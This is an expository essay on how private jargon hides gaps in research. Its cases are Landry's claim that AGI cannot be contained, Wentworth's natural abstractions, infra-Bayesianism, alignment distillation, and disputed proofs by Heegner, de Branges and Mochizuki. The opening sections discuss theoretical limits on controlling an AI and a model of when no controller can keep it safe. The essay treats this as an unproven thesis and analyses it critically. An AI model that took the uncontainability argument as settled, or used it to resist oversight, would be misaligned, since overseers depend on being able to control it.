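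Another reader suggested that if the argument were correct, an aligned AI could presumably work this out and might shut itself down before it became dangerous, as a villager bitten by a werewolf might kill himself to protect his neighbours. A defender replied that this assumes the AI starts out aligned and stays aligned long enough to act. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the shutdown as guaranteed, but Petillo's conclusion covers an AI with any initial goals, so defenders still have to explain why an AI that started out aligned would not shut itself down in time.

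### The attempt at a mathematical version

In November 2024 Ellen invited mathematicians to help formalise part of the argument. His project description, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), acknowledges that nobody had yet written a theorem in mathematical notation that proves the claim from sound premises about the physical world. It describes Landry's existing version as a combination of computer programs and precise analytical language that other researchers could not access.

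Landry found a simpler model over five conversations with Sandberg, and it took eight hours to convey it clearly to him. In his own outline, Sandberg treats the impossibility of control as a thesis to analyse. He proposed representing the AI and its control system by functions that turn strings of zeros and ones into other strings. The functions would vary in complexity and in "hashiness", or how thoroughly they mix information.

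Suppose an AI's behaviour depends on 20 switches, which can be set in 1,048,576 ways, and some settings are harmful. If only switch 3 affects whether a setting is harmful, a controller can prevent harm by watching that switch. But if the outcome depends on all 20, mixed so thoroughly that flipping any one may turn a safe outcome into a harmful one, a simple controller may have to test every setting. A theorem could show that beyond a certain amount of mixing, no controller simpler than the AI can keep it safe.

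Such a theorem would apply to real systems only if they mixed information in this way. Engineers might be able to build an AI whose dangerous actions all depend on something easy to monitor, like switch 3. A critic of Landry's who had read the research proposal similarly expected a valid result that would be only slightly relevant to AI because its premises were too strong. The critic had given up on Landry's book but was willing to take a mathematical version seriously before it existed, and did not expect a paper by Landry and Sandberg to be crankery.

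Ellen asked volunteers not to look for flaws until they understood the model, and admitted that he could not give them good evidence in advance that the effort was worth their time. He also asked them to write out the reasoning in their own words so that Landry could check their understanding. This is a good way to catch mistranslations, but it relies on Landry to judge whether a translation is right.

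The team hoped to draft at least one paper by the following April. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* separates the theoretical limits to controlling an AI, the processes that those limits make uncontrollable, and the final proof that long-term safety is impossible. The first paper was to cover only the limits. The team postponed the claim that selection drives an uncontrolled AI towards conditions that kill people, so even a successful proof would have left much of Petillo's chain without mathematical support. No finished paper seems to have appeared by October 2026, though one may exist as a draft or under another title.

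## Natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism restated in standard mathematics

Landry's argument still lacks a mathematical version that outsiders can check, but two other alignment frameworks, John Wentworth's natural abstractions and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, now have one. Both frameworks grew through long series of forum posts with many coined terms. Readers, and later the founders themselves, restated much of the material in terms of probability theory.

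Neither framework is still one person's work. Wentworth now writes with David Lorell, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* also lists Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat and estimates the total effort at one to ten full-time researchers. Kosoy developed part of her work in a master's thesis with an academic adviser, and others have written introductions to it. Both frameworks also attracted readers whom most solo researchers never get. Soares studied Wentworth's work because he had once pursued the same hope, and he questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours that they took together.

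### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of its hairs is moving, because noise wipes out the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse. Wentworth hypothesizes that the world generally allows small summaries of this kind, and that many different minds learn the same ones. If AI systems share most human concepts, it will be easier to tell them what to value and to understand what they have learned.

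John Wentworth developed the idea of natural abstractions over several years in many posts that built on one another, and stated most of the definitions and proofs informally. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out the claims and theorems one by one, after checking their understanding with him in person. They separated two ideas that readers had often conflated. The first is that many minds converge on similar abstractions. The second is that these abstractions consist of redundant information, which can be recovered from many different parts of a system. For example, a gear's rotation speed is redundant because someone could work it out from any small patch of the gear, whereas the velocity of a single atom can't be recovered from the rest of the gear.

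They divided these two ideas into nine smaller claims, so a reader could accept that minds converge but doubt that redundancy explains it, or accept both and doubt that natural abstractions are distinct enough to be counted.

### The Telephone theorem

Wentworth named an early result, the Telephone Theorem, after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player can pass on only what she heard, so information about the original message never increases. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and far enough down the line each player knows almost exactly as much about the original as the next one does. Chan, Lang and Jenner turned Wentworth's sketch of this argument into a full proof.

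Wentworth had also concluded that distant parts of a large system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary", meaning a few numbers. The theorem does not imply this stronger claim. If every player repeats a 1,000-digit number perfectly, the information levels off at once, and the surviving summary is all 1,000 digits.

His notation made this easy to miss. He wrote *fₙ* for the summary at step *n*, and a reader could take that for something short and meaningful, like a temperature. The standard notation, P(*M*₁ | *Mₙ*), gives the reader no reason to assume the summary is small. It stands for the probability of each possible original message given what arrived at step *n*.

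The theorem also includes the phrase "deterministic constraint", which sounds as if the summaries at neighbouring steps eventually become equal. Imagine that the players pass on a single word, "heads" or "tails", and that each gets it wrong 10% of the time. After *n* passes, the word is correct with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ,

which is 55.4% after ten passes and 54.3% after eleven. The two summaries get closer together as the line gets longer, but they are never equal at any step. Wentworth knew this and devoted a section of his original post to it. He left it out of a later overview, where a newcomer might have met the theorem for the first time.

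### Gaps that the author had missed

The reviewers also proved a theorem that Wentworth had generalised from a 1930s statistical result by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. Roughly, if a few numbers can summarise a large body of data without losing information about the unknown parameters, then most of the data must follow a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution. Wentworth had hoped to show that natural abstractions always take this form. By the time of the review, he had found that his proof was wrong and thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false.

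Soares had found a different problem with the same theorem, which involves two quantities, Θ and *G*. In a survey of people's heights, Θ would be the country's average height, and *G* would be the rule that estimates it from the heights of the people surveyed. The theorem assumes that a simple *G* exists. Soares wanted to know why simple summaries are so common in nature, and he thought this assumption came close to assuming the answer. Wentworth said he had constantly forgotten to distinguish the two quantities and agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

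This exchange supports the claim that unclear terms hide gaps, even from the person who wrote them. It also shows that mathematical symbols alone don't prevent this, since Θ and *G* had different definitions and Wentworth still merged them until somebody asked which one the argument depended on.

Soares made the most progress when he could reduce a claim to a small example. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a group will sometimes pass up a guaranteed gain. In Soares's example, an alien offers a two-person market a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. The alien then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses, although each of them would have gained $2 from accepting both deals. Soares pointed out that two capable people would accept both, or sign a contract in advance to share the proceeds. He had failed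 several times to explain this in abstract terms, but Wentworth changed his mind after Soares gave this example.

Soares was less successful with a theorem about redundant information, which turned out to hold only for infinitely many variables. He had been trying to apply it to the concept of a window, and objected that there are only finitely many windows. He eventually gave up without finding a finite version, though he expected that someone could repair the result.

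### What Wentworth accepted and what he disputed

The reviewers criticised Wentworth for engaging too little with existing work. They showed that his procedure for finding redundant information, which repeatedly redraws one variable at random while holding the others fixed, is almost the same as Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. They also listed related ideas from machine learning, neuroscience, psychology and philosophy. After the review appeared, a physicist commented that his own field studies quantum variables that leave copies of themselves in many separate places, for similar reasons. Someone had sent him the review after hearing him describe his research. He was new to the framework but could recognise it once it was explained in terms he knew, as one would expect if private terms keep ideas from people who work on similar ones.

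They had a more serious objection about the choice of variables. In a simple example, two coin tosses determine the positions of two particles on a line. One toss puts the midpoint between the particles at +2 or −2, and the other decides which particle sits half a unit to the right of the midpoint and which sits half a unit to the left. Each particle's position can then be worked out from the other's, so this description is highly redundant. But the midpoint and the signed gap between the particles describe the system equally well, and they carry no information about each other because they come from separate tosses. If abstractions are redundant information, they seem to depend on how the observer describes the world.

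Wentworth replied that the laws of physics, in which things mostly affect their neighbours, strongly favour some ways of dividing up the world. One reviewer remained sceptical, because physicists often use a centre of mass and find it reasonable.

He agreed with much of the rest. His theory covered what information two minds share but not how they encode it, so a number and its prime factors would count as equivalent under it even if no computer could find the factors. He accepted that the theorems about infinite limits needed finite versions, and that in his excitement he had claimed too much for one of them. But he defended his informal style. He thought researchers should formalise an idea only once they have found the right way to do it, and that academic habits push people to make work defensible at the expense of finding the truth quickly. The reviewer answered that more precision would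 also help him find the truth more quickly.

Both positions are reasonable for a first draft. Wentworth's is weaker for published theorems, because other people had begun to rely on them. The reviewers wrote partly because they thought some junior researchers were too optimistic about the agenda. They proved two results that he had published about a year and a half earlier, and for which nobody else had written out full proofs.

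### Natural latents

The later work deals with some of these problems. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when one person's concepts are guaranteed to be translatable into another's. Alice and Bob both observe two things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and make exactly the same predictions about them. Each explains the observations using a latent, a variable that they infer but do not see directly. Their latents may be quite different, and Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out the value of hers from the value of Bob's, whichever latent he has chosen.

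She gets this guarantee if her latent meets two conditions.

- **Mediation:** *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once she knows the latent, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** she could work out the latent from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. They assume that Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition, but they don't require it to be redundant.

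In the exact case, the proof is short. Given any value of Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. Alice can calculate her latent from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Her latent therefore has just one value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

A biased coin shows why redundancy matters. Alice and Bob will see only two flips. Alice thinks the coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her latent is this bias, and it satisfies mediation because the flips are independent given the bias. Bob's model doesn't include a bias. He thinks the first flip is heads half the time and the second matches it two thirds of the time. His predictions are identical to Alice's. For example, both expect two heads with probability 1/3. Bob's latent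 is the result of the first flip, which isn't enough to work out the coin's bias.

With 1,000 flips per batch, however, Alice can estimate the bias with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or less if the coin is far from fair. She therefore gets nearly the same estimate from either of two batches. Any latent of Bob's that explains why the batches resemble each other must also contain roughly the same information about the bias.

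Wentworth and Lorell put a number on "nearly" for a simpler quantity, the median of a batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two medians might differ only if the bias is within about three percentage points of one half, which is 6% of the possible range. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Their theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, as does any other latent that makes the two batches independent.

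So the result applies to finite data and comes with a margin of error, as the reviewers had wanted, but it does not settle their other objections. Alice and Bob have to agree in advance on how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂. The theorem guarantees that her latent is a function of his, but not that anybody could compute the function in a reasonable time. Many systems have no natural latent at all. The theorem also can't show whether people and AI systems use such latents, which is an empirical question.

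The paper still uses private vocabulary, calling a variable that satisfies redundancy a "redund" and one step of the proof the "Dangly Bit Lemma". Neither term causes much trouble, because each has a one-line definition in standard notation, so readers can ignore the names. This suggests that coined words are only a small obstacle when readers can replace them immediately.

The theorem also suggests a test for the invented framework of coherent systems and stable anchors. Suppose its author can identify "the anchor" from either of two separate sets of logs, and the anchor explains everything the two sets have in common. Then anyone else who predicts the logs equally well already has the concept in some form, and her term can be translated even if nobody has done so yet. If either condition fails, someone else could make the same predictions without having anything that corresponds to an anchor.

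### Infra-Bayesianism and hypotheses that are all false

A Bayesian agent spreads its probability over a set of hypotheses and adjusts it as evidence arrives. This works well if one of the hypotheses is true, but can fail otherwise. For example, an agent might consider only coins with a fixed bias but observe one that alternates perfectly between heads and tails. It will become more and more confident that the coin is fair and keep guessing at random, when it could be right every time.

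*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which opens a 2025 introduction by Brittany Gelb, calls an environment non-realizable if none of the agent's hypotheses matches it. It argues that this is the most realistic case, because the real world is too complex for an agent to model completely. Non-realizability is especially hard to avoid when the agent is part of the world it models or when that world contains other agents.

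Kosoy and Appel's solution is to let a hypothesis leave some things open. An agent could believe, for instance, that every second flip will be tails and have no opinion about the others. A single probability distribution can't express this, since it has to assign some probability to each of the other flips. The agent instead uses the set of all distributions that fit its belief, and judges each action by how well it would do on average under the worst distribution in the set.

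The use of sets of probability distributions is decades old. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Isaac Levi called such sets credal sets, and that Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. A credal set is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

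The share of red balls in an urn is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. A ticket that pays $1 if the next ball is red is worth $0.30 in the worst case, when the share is 0.3. A ticket that pays $1 if the ball is not red is worth $0.40 in the worst case, when the share is 0.6. Together the tickets are certain to pay $1, but their worst-case values add up to only $0.70. For an agent with a single probability, the two values would always add up to $1.

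*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses credal sets to study AI regulation, explains the difference in terms of prices. An ordinary Bayesian has one fair price at which she would either buy or sell a bet. An agent with a credal set has a maximum buying price and a higher minimum selling price. She would pay up to $0.30 for the ticket on red and sell it for no less than $0.60, and would neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

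She could also toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. If the share of red is *p*, she wins with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5, whatever *p* is. So randomising guarantees her a better chance of winning than either ticket alone, as long as nobody can change the urn after seeing her toss. The reasoning is familiar from game theory, because an agent that assumes the worst behaves as if it had an opponent.

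Most of the basic vocabulary therefore has a standard equivalent or an obvious relative, as the following table shows.

| Infra-Bayesian term | In standard terms |
|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | A credal set |
| Infra-kernel | A rule that assigns a credal set, not a single distribution, to each input |
| Crisp causal law | A rule that gives, for each policy, the credal set of possible histories |
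| Infra-regret | The gap between a policy's worst-case loss and the smallest worst-case loss that any policy could achieve |
| a-measure | A weighted probability distribution plus a constant |

This restatement makes it easy for a critic to see that the framework's most questionable assumption is the choice of which distributions go in the set. If the agent knew nothing about the urn, the share of red could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent would value both tickets at zero. Sets that are too wide make an agent uselessly cautious, while sets that are too narrow leave it with the same problem as an ordinary Bayesian. The worst-case rule doesn't determine which sets to use, so the agent must learn them from experience.

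### What credal sets leave out

The last row of the table has no counterpart in the theory of credal sets. The entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, explains that infradistributions generalise credal sets as credal sets generalise probability distributions. An infradistribution needs the extra constant to handle new evidence.

A variation on Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows what goes wrong without it. The urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Ticket A pays $1 if the ball drawn is red or yellow, and ticket B pays $1 if it is blue or yellow. An agent that judges each ticket by its worst case will choose B, because B pays with probability 60/90 whatever the mixture, while A pays with probability only 30/90 if none of the balls is yellow.

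Somebody now draws a ball, announces that it is not yellow, and lets the agent exchange its ticket. If the agent updates every distribution in its credal set by the usual rule, it exchanges B for A. Ticket B now pays only on blue, and there may be no blue balls, so its worst-case value is zero. Ticket A now pays only on red, and at least a third of the red and blue balls are red. But both tickets pay on yellow, so an agent that always makes this exchange effectively holds A from the beginning. It has given up a guaranteed 60/90 chance of winning for one that could be as low as 30/90.

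The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by remembering what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. If there are *n* blue balls, that amount is (60 − *n*)/90, and the agent adds it to the value of each ticket:

- Ticket A: 30/90 + (60 − *n*)/90 = (90 − *n*)/90, which is 30/90 in the worst case.
- Ticket B: *n*/90 + (60 − *n*)/90 = 60/90 in every case.

The agent therefore keeps B, as planned. The added amount is the constant in an a-measure. This constant differs for each possible urn, so the agent can't recover it from the updated probabilities alone.

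*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, a newsletter post by an outside reader, reached the same result by translating the update rule one term at a time. It replaced "signed measure" with generalised probability distribution, and "indicator function for a fuzzy set" with generalised observation. The remaining function, *g*, had no obvious meaning. The post explains that *g* represents how much the agent cares about outcomes that the evidence has made unlikely or impossible, and then sets it to zero. In a simple case with two priors, the resulting update is "basically Bayes".

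This is a good way to introduce the idea, but a reader who stopped there could conclude that infra-Bayesianism is an old theory under a new name. With *g* at zero, the agent no longer keeps a record of what it would have won on yellow. Anyone translating unfamiliar terms into familiar ones has to note whatever has no familiar equivalent, because that may be the author's main contribution.

Gelb's introduction also leaves out the constant, but does so openly. According to *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series first motivates the theory, then summarizes ordinary reinforcement learning, and then presents the infra-Bayesian versions of the same concepts, restricted to credal sets for mathematical simplicity. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* covers the ordinary theory in notation that carries over to the new one, so readers learn the new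 terms as changes to something they already know.

Readers of the series could soon disagree about specific definitions. One wrote that, after the first two parts, they had expected credal sets to play a different role in the definition of regret, and suggested an alternative. Someone replied that the suggestion did not address non-realizability, and gave an example. Landry's readers, by contrast, needed years of summaries before they could argue about a single step.

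### From forum posts to papers

Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), applied the idea to one of the simplest problems in machine learning. A gambler has to find out which of several slot machines, or arms, to play while playing them. In the thesis, each arm has an unknown credal set instead of an unknown probability of winning. The abstract describes this in terms of credal sets, lower previsions (Walley's name for worst-case expected values), regret and zero-sum games, and does not use the word "infra-Bayesian".

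Suppose that machine A pays $1 with a probability that can vary between 0.3 and 0.6, and machine B with a probability that can vary between 0.4 and 0.5. Someone who knew this could guarantee an expected total of $400 over 1,000 rounds by playing only B. A learner who tries A 200 times first can guarantee only 200 × 0.3 + 800 × 0.4 = $380, so her regret is $20 in the worst case. If A paid with probability 0.6 throughout, she could have expected $600 from playing only A, but that doesn't count toward her regret because nobody could have guaranteed it. Kosoy gives an algorithm that limits this kind of regret for certain classes of hypotheses, and proves a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm in some special cases.

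Later papers have begun to compare this work with other research. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, from October 2026, cites Kosoy alongside a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in which each hypothesis allows several correct answers and the learner must give any one of them. It also explains how its target differs from that of smoothed online learning, where the learner knows the credal set from the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) keeps the original name but relates the method to the work of Levi and Walley, and identifies the constant as the difference.

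A citation shows that specialists can now see how the work relates to existing research, and a specialist who thinks the constant is unnecessary could say so in a paragraph. Two researchers in different fields would have had much more trouble comparing "infra-regret" with anything. The citation doesn't show that the idea is right or that it will help with alignment.

### Distillation

Alignment researchers often call this kind of rewriting distillation. Chris Olah and Shan Carter argued for it in their 2017 essay *Research Debt*. They compared badly explained research to a debt, because everyone who enters the field later has to work harder to understand it.

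In *Call For Distillers* (April 2022), Wentworth wrote that many technical alignment researchers, including himself to some extent, are "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their results. He published one of his posts on redundant information about two months after working out the rough mathematics because it took so long to explain, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good. He proposed two roles, an independent distiller who would explain published work and an adjunct distiller who would work alongside one researcher or a small team. He thought the scarce skills in both roles were inventing examples and finding the intuitive core of a mathematical argument.

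A volunteer who distilled one of Wentworth's posts reported that understanding the mathematics took two or three hours. Writing the explanation took about three days, plus around two hours of Wentworth's time. If those three days were 24 working hours and the result saves each reader two hours, 13 readers would save as much time as the two of them spent on the writing. But the volunteer was dissatisfied, because the original's point had come to seem fairly obvious and the new version used too many words to make it. This could mean that the distillation failed, or that it correctly showed how little the original contained.

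Others organised the work on a larger scale. A student group at the University of California, Berkeley ran a contest that received 48 entries from 26 universities and gave first prize to an explanation of another of Wentworth's research programmes. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a course that began at about the same time and later became a kind of study circle. The contest's organiser judged it largely by how many promising students it had brought into the field, which is a sensible goal but different from making research easier to check.

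A later commenter on *Call For Distillers* described a wave of distillation projects, some great and many "kinda meh", and admitted to flinching at the word "distillation" in a title. The commenter thought this was because people often write distillations to learn a subject, so beginners produce most of them. Wentworth had asked for people who would specialise in the skill, but the contests mainly produced one-off attempts.

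He later agreed that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck. In a comment on *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, he suggested that funders could pay the few people who are already very good at explaining. He thought these people should be unusually easy to find, because even readers who know little about a subject can tell whether an explanation makes sense to them.

That test works for clarity but not for accuracy. A good writer could have explained the Telephone theorem clearly while repeating the mistake about low-dimensional summaries, and readers who knew little about it would have been pleased. Chan, Lang and Jenner found the mistake because they tried to prove the claim. Soares found the gap between Θ and *G* in much the same way, by asking what each symbol would be in a particular case. Some researchers have objected to separating distillation from research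 because a person who explains a result carefully may discover that it is wrong.

The word "distillation" has caused some confusion. One reader pointed out that other fields manage with "writing", "teaching" and "explaining", and wondered why alignment needed a special term. Another thought it described the wrong process, because a dense text usually needs diluting.

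## Three proofs in unfamiliar terms: Heegner, de Branges and Mochizuki

Ellen defended Landry's reasoning by comparing it to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which come from a field where readers can often find out how good an unfamiliar text was. Mathematicians usually come to agree on whether a proof works, even if it takes them years.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, show that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute. To make arithmetic refer to its own formulas, he gave each symbol a numerical code and encoded each formula as a product of prime powers. Symbols with the codes 3, 1 and 2 become 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600, and factorising 600 recovers the codes.

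This method was roundabout, and it is simpler to read the codes as the digits of a number. But a strange proof can still be a good one if its steps are written out. Gödel's readers could carry out every step, and later mathematicians could change the coding and keep the theorems. In *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, Popescu and Traytel used a program that checks proofs to analyse which conditions the theorems need.

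### Heegner's wrong citation

In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a proof of a conjecture about factorisation that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Among the positive whole numbers, 6 breaks down into primes only as 2 × 3. If we also allow numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole, then 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. In its modern form, the conjecture is that only nine number systems of this type, each built from the square root of a negative number, have unique factorisation, the last of which involves √−163.

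Heegner had worked in electronics for many years and never held a university post. According to a review on the MaRDI portal, he was 58 when his paper came out, had recently been seriously ill and seems to have been living in considerable poverty. The article *Kurt Heegner* gives a more specific reason for the paper's poor reception. He had quoted a part of Heinrich Weber's work that mathematicians knew to be wrong, although his proof never used it.

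Here, a reader who checked one claim to save time and stopped when it proved wrong would have rejected a sound proof. Anyone who spotted the bad citation also needed to check whether the proof depended on it.

Heegner's proof came to be accepted because other people solved the problem. He died in 1965, the year before Alan Baker published a solution, and Harold Stark published another in 1967. According to Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, various mathematicians re-examined Heegner's paper and found it sound only after these solutions appeared. Once they knew his conclusion was true, his proof was much more likely to be worth the time it took to read. Bryan Birch announced in 1967 that it was essentially correct, and Stark returned to it in a 1969 paper, *On the "gap" in a theorem of Heegner*.

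Caeiro and Darmon describe the proof in today's terms. Each number system on Gauss's list gives a point with whole-number coordinates on a certain curve, so finding all the points gives the complete list. The hardest cases come down to the equation

*y*² = 2*x*(*x*³ + 1).

It has six whole-number solutions: *y* = 0 when *x* is −1 or 0, *y* = ±2 when *x* is 1, and *y* = ±6 when *x* is 2. They correspond to six of the nine systems, including the one with √−163. A reader can confirm them in a minute, and the remaining work is to show that there are no others.

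Heegner's paper did contain a neglected idea. Birch built on it to develop what are now called Heegner points, which have become important in number theory. But a private vocabulary can't explain the delay in taking up the idea, because Heegner had taken much of his material from Weber's textbook.

### The Leningrad seminar

The proof of the Bieberbach conjecture was the biggest mathematical news of 1984, according to Zorn, in *The Bieberbach Conjecture*. The conjecture was 68 years old. It concerns functions of a complex number *z*,

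*f*(*z*) = *z* + *a*₂*z*² + *a*₃*z*³ + …,

that send every point inside a circle of radius 1 to a different place. Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured that the *n*th coefficient of such a function can never be larger than *n* in size. The function *z* + 2*z*² + 3*z*³ + … reaches the limit at every step.

Louis de Branges of Purdue University had proved a stronger conjecture by the Soviet mathematician I. M. Milin. His first version was very long, and its minor mistakes made some mathematicians sceptical. He happened to be due in the Soviet Union that April on an academic exchange. Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that Milin was in Leningrad, so a series of lectures could be arranged for him and his students. Few people had given the work serious attention when the lectures were scheduled.

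One member of the seminar, E. G. Emel'ianov, spent three weeks preparing the others by presenting an older paper by de Branges. He was the first to confirm the proof. De Branges had arrived at it through functional analysis, which studies whole spaces of functions, and Emel'ianov found a variant that didn't require knowing that field. In *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, de Branges thanks the seminar and acknowledges that the argument Milin and a colleague accepted as a proof was Emel'ianov's. FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) report that Emel'ianov, Milin and G. V. Kuz'mina circulated a "distillation" of the argument, and that de Branges published a similar version.

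The seminar kept everything the proof needed but removed the steps that had led de Branges to it. A reader of only the short version can check each line and still wonder how anyone thought of it. Others shortened the proof further. *The Bieberbach Conjecture and Milin's Functionals* (1999) says that between 1984 and 1997 analysts from several countries simplified every component of the original approach.

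De Branges also got help with a gap in his argument, which needed certain sums of polynomials never to be negative. Richard Askey pointed out that he and George Gasper had proved the necessary inequalities in 1976, for entirely different reasons. Askey could recognise what was missing because it was a statement about polynomials he already knew. If de Branges had been able to state it only in his own terms, Askey would have had to learn those terms before he could tell him that the inequalities had already been proved.

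De Branges has since announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, but other mathematicians have not accepted them. His earlier success was a good reason to look at the new proofs, since it showed that he could be right when his writing was hard to follow, but each one still has to be checked and found correct.

### Two copies of the same numbers

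Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers in 2012 that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums of two whole numbers with no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30, and 128 is about 30 to the power 1.43. The conjecture says that for any power above 1, such as 1.01, the sum exceeds the product of the primes raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

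Mochizuki based his proof of the abc conjecture on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he had built largely alone and which has its own terms, such as "Hodge theater" and "Θ-pilot". The dispute is about one step in the third paper, from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. According to nLab's *Mochizuki's corollary 3.12*, the conjecture follows if the corollary is true.

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains the idea with a simpler model. Take two copies of a number system and link each number *x* in one copy to *xᴺ* in the other. The link respects multiplication, since (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3². It does not respect addition, since (2 + 3)² is 25 and 2² + 3² is 13. It also multiplies a number's height, which is the logarithm of its size, by *N*. Suppose we could show that the height nevertheless stays the same, apart from an error of at most *E*. Then

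*N* × *h* ≤ *h* + *E*, so *h* ≤ *E*/(*N* − 1).

With *N* = 5 and *E* = 8, for example, no height could exceed 2. The proof of abc requires a limit of this kind on the heights of certain curves, and Corollary 3.12 is supposed to supply the comparison between the two heights.

The Fields medalist Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued in 2018 that this step fails. They simplified the theory by treating its many copies of the same object as one. The simple model roughly illustrates their objection. Suppose *h* = 10 and *N* = 5, so the linked number has height 50. We could measure the second copy on a scale five times as coarse, on which 50 reads as 10. The two heights then agree only because we chose the scale to make them agree, so we learn nothing about *h*. If we keep a single scale, the error must be at least 40, and the formula gives only that *h* is at most 40/4 = 10, which we already knew.

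### Whether the translation lost the content

Mochizuki replied that the simplification removed distinctions on which the theory depends. Removing distinctions can create a contradiction that the original did not contain. For example, water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, which is 212 degrees Fahrenheit. A translator who deletes the names of the scales as redundant gets "100 = 212".

In Mochizuki's account, the two copies share their multiplication and certain groups of symmetries, but not their addition. He says an algorithm can use the shared parts alone to construct a "common container" for both copies, in which one can legitimately compare the heights. He called his critics the "redundant copies school" in Mochizuki (2021), *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, written when the four papers finally appeared in a journal. His *Report on the Current Situation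 Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) returned to the question of when one may identify two copies.

An author who says that a translation lost something can show where the loss changes the result. This is easy with the two temperature scales, because anyone can use the conversion rule, °F = 1.8 × °C + 32, to compare readings. It can also be done for infra-Bayesianism, since leaving out its extra constant leads to choosing the worse ticket in the urn example. For IUT, the equivalent would be a derivation that outsiders can follow in which keeping the copies apart makes the error small. Mochizuki says his papers contain this derivation, but his critics say they can't find it.

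Other mathematicians disagree about how serious the objection is. nLab states that Scholze and Stix showed the proof to be incorrect. Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, followed the subject for years and concluded that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication. He therefore considers the proof unresolved.

Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a position between the two sides. He argues that arithmetic does come in many distinct versions, so the copies need not be redundant. But he also finds a gap, because the theorem Mochizuki relies on gives no effective way to exhibit these versions or establish their properties. Joshi offers a wider theory to fill it. If he is right, Scholze and Stix had reason to say that something was missing, and Mochizuki had reason to say that they had simplified too much. Somebody would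 still have to check Joshi's theory, which is also long and unfamiliar.

### Proof checking as translation

Two groups are now trying to settle the matter by rewriting the argument in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The user has to define every term and justify every step, and Lean then checks that every step follows, regardless of the author's reputation.

In the invented framework of coherent systems, Lean would reject the three circular definitions if their author entered them as ordinary definitions, because each has to rest on terms that Lean already has. She could get round this by declaring "coherent", "stable anchor" and "bounded drift" as undefined properties and assuming that each implies the next. Lean would then accept her proof, but anyone who read the code would see that she had assumed everything she set out to show.

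The first group is the LANA Project, which ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) made public in March after more than a year and a half of work. Its members include Kedlaya and Yuichiro Hoshi, an IUT expert from Mochizuki's institute. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led a project to check a theorem of Scholze's in Lean, are also members. Commelin had said he would consider IUT only if experts in it took part.

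The team met intensively in four countries, and Hoshi explained the theory in as much detail as the others wanted, but they kept getting stuck at the same point. Topaz said they could now state that point precisely enough to write it in Lean, but could not get past it. Hoshi said the trouble was in the logic leading from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, where many of his colleagues still felt there was an "insurmountable wall". The team had not decided whether the fault lay in the proof or in their own understanding, and planned to publish the details that July.

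This is modest progress. Kedlaya recalled a 2015 workshop at Oxford where many specialists tried to understand the theory without a breakthrough. Eleven years later, a group that includes one of the theory's defenders agrees on where outsiders get stuck. Petillo's restatement of Landry's argument did something similar when it drew readers' attention to step 5.

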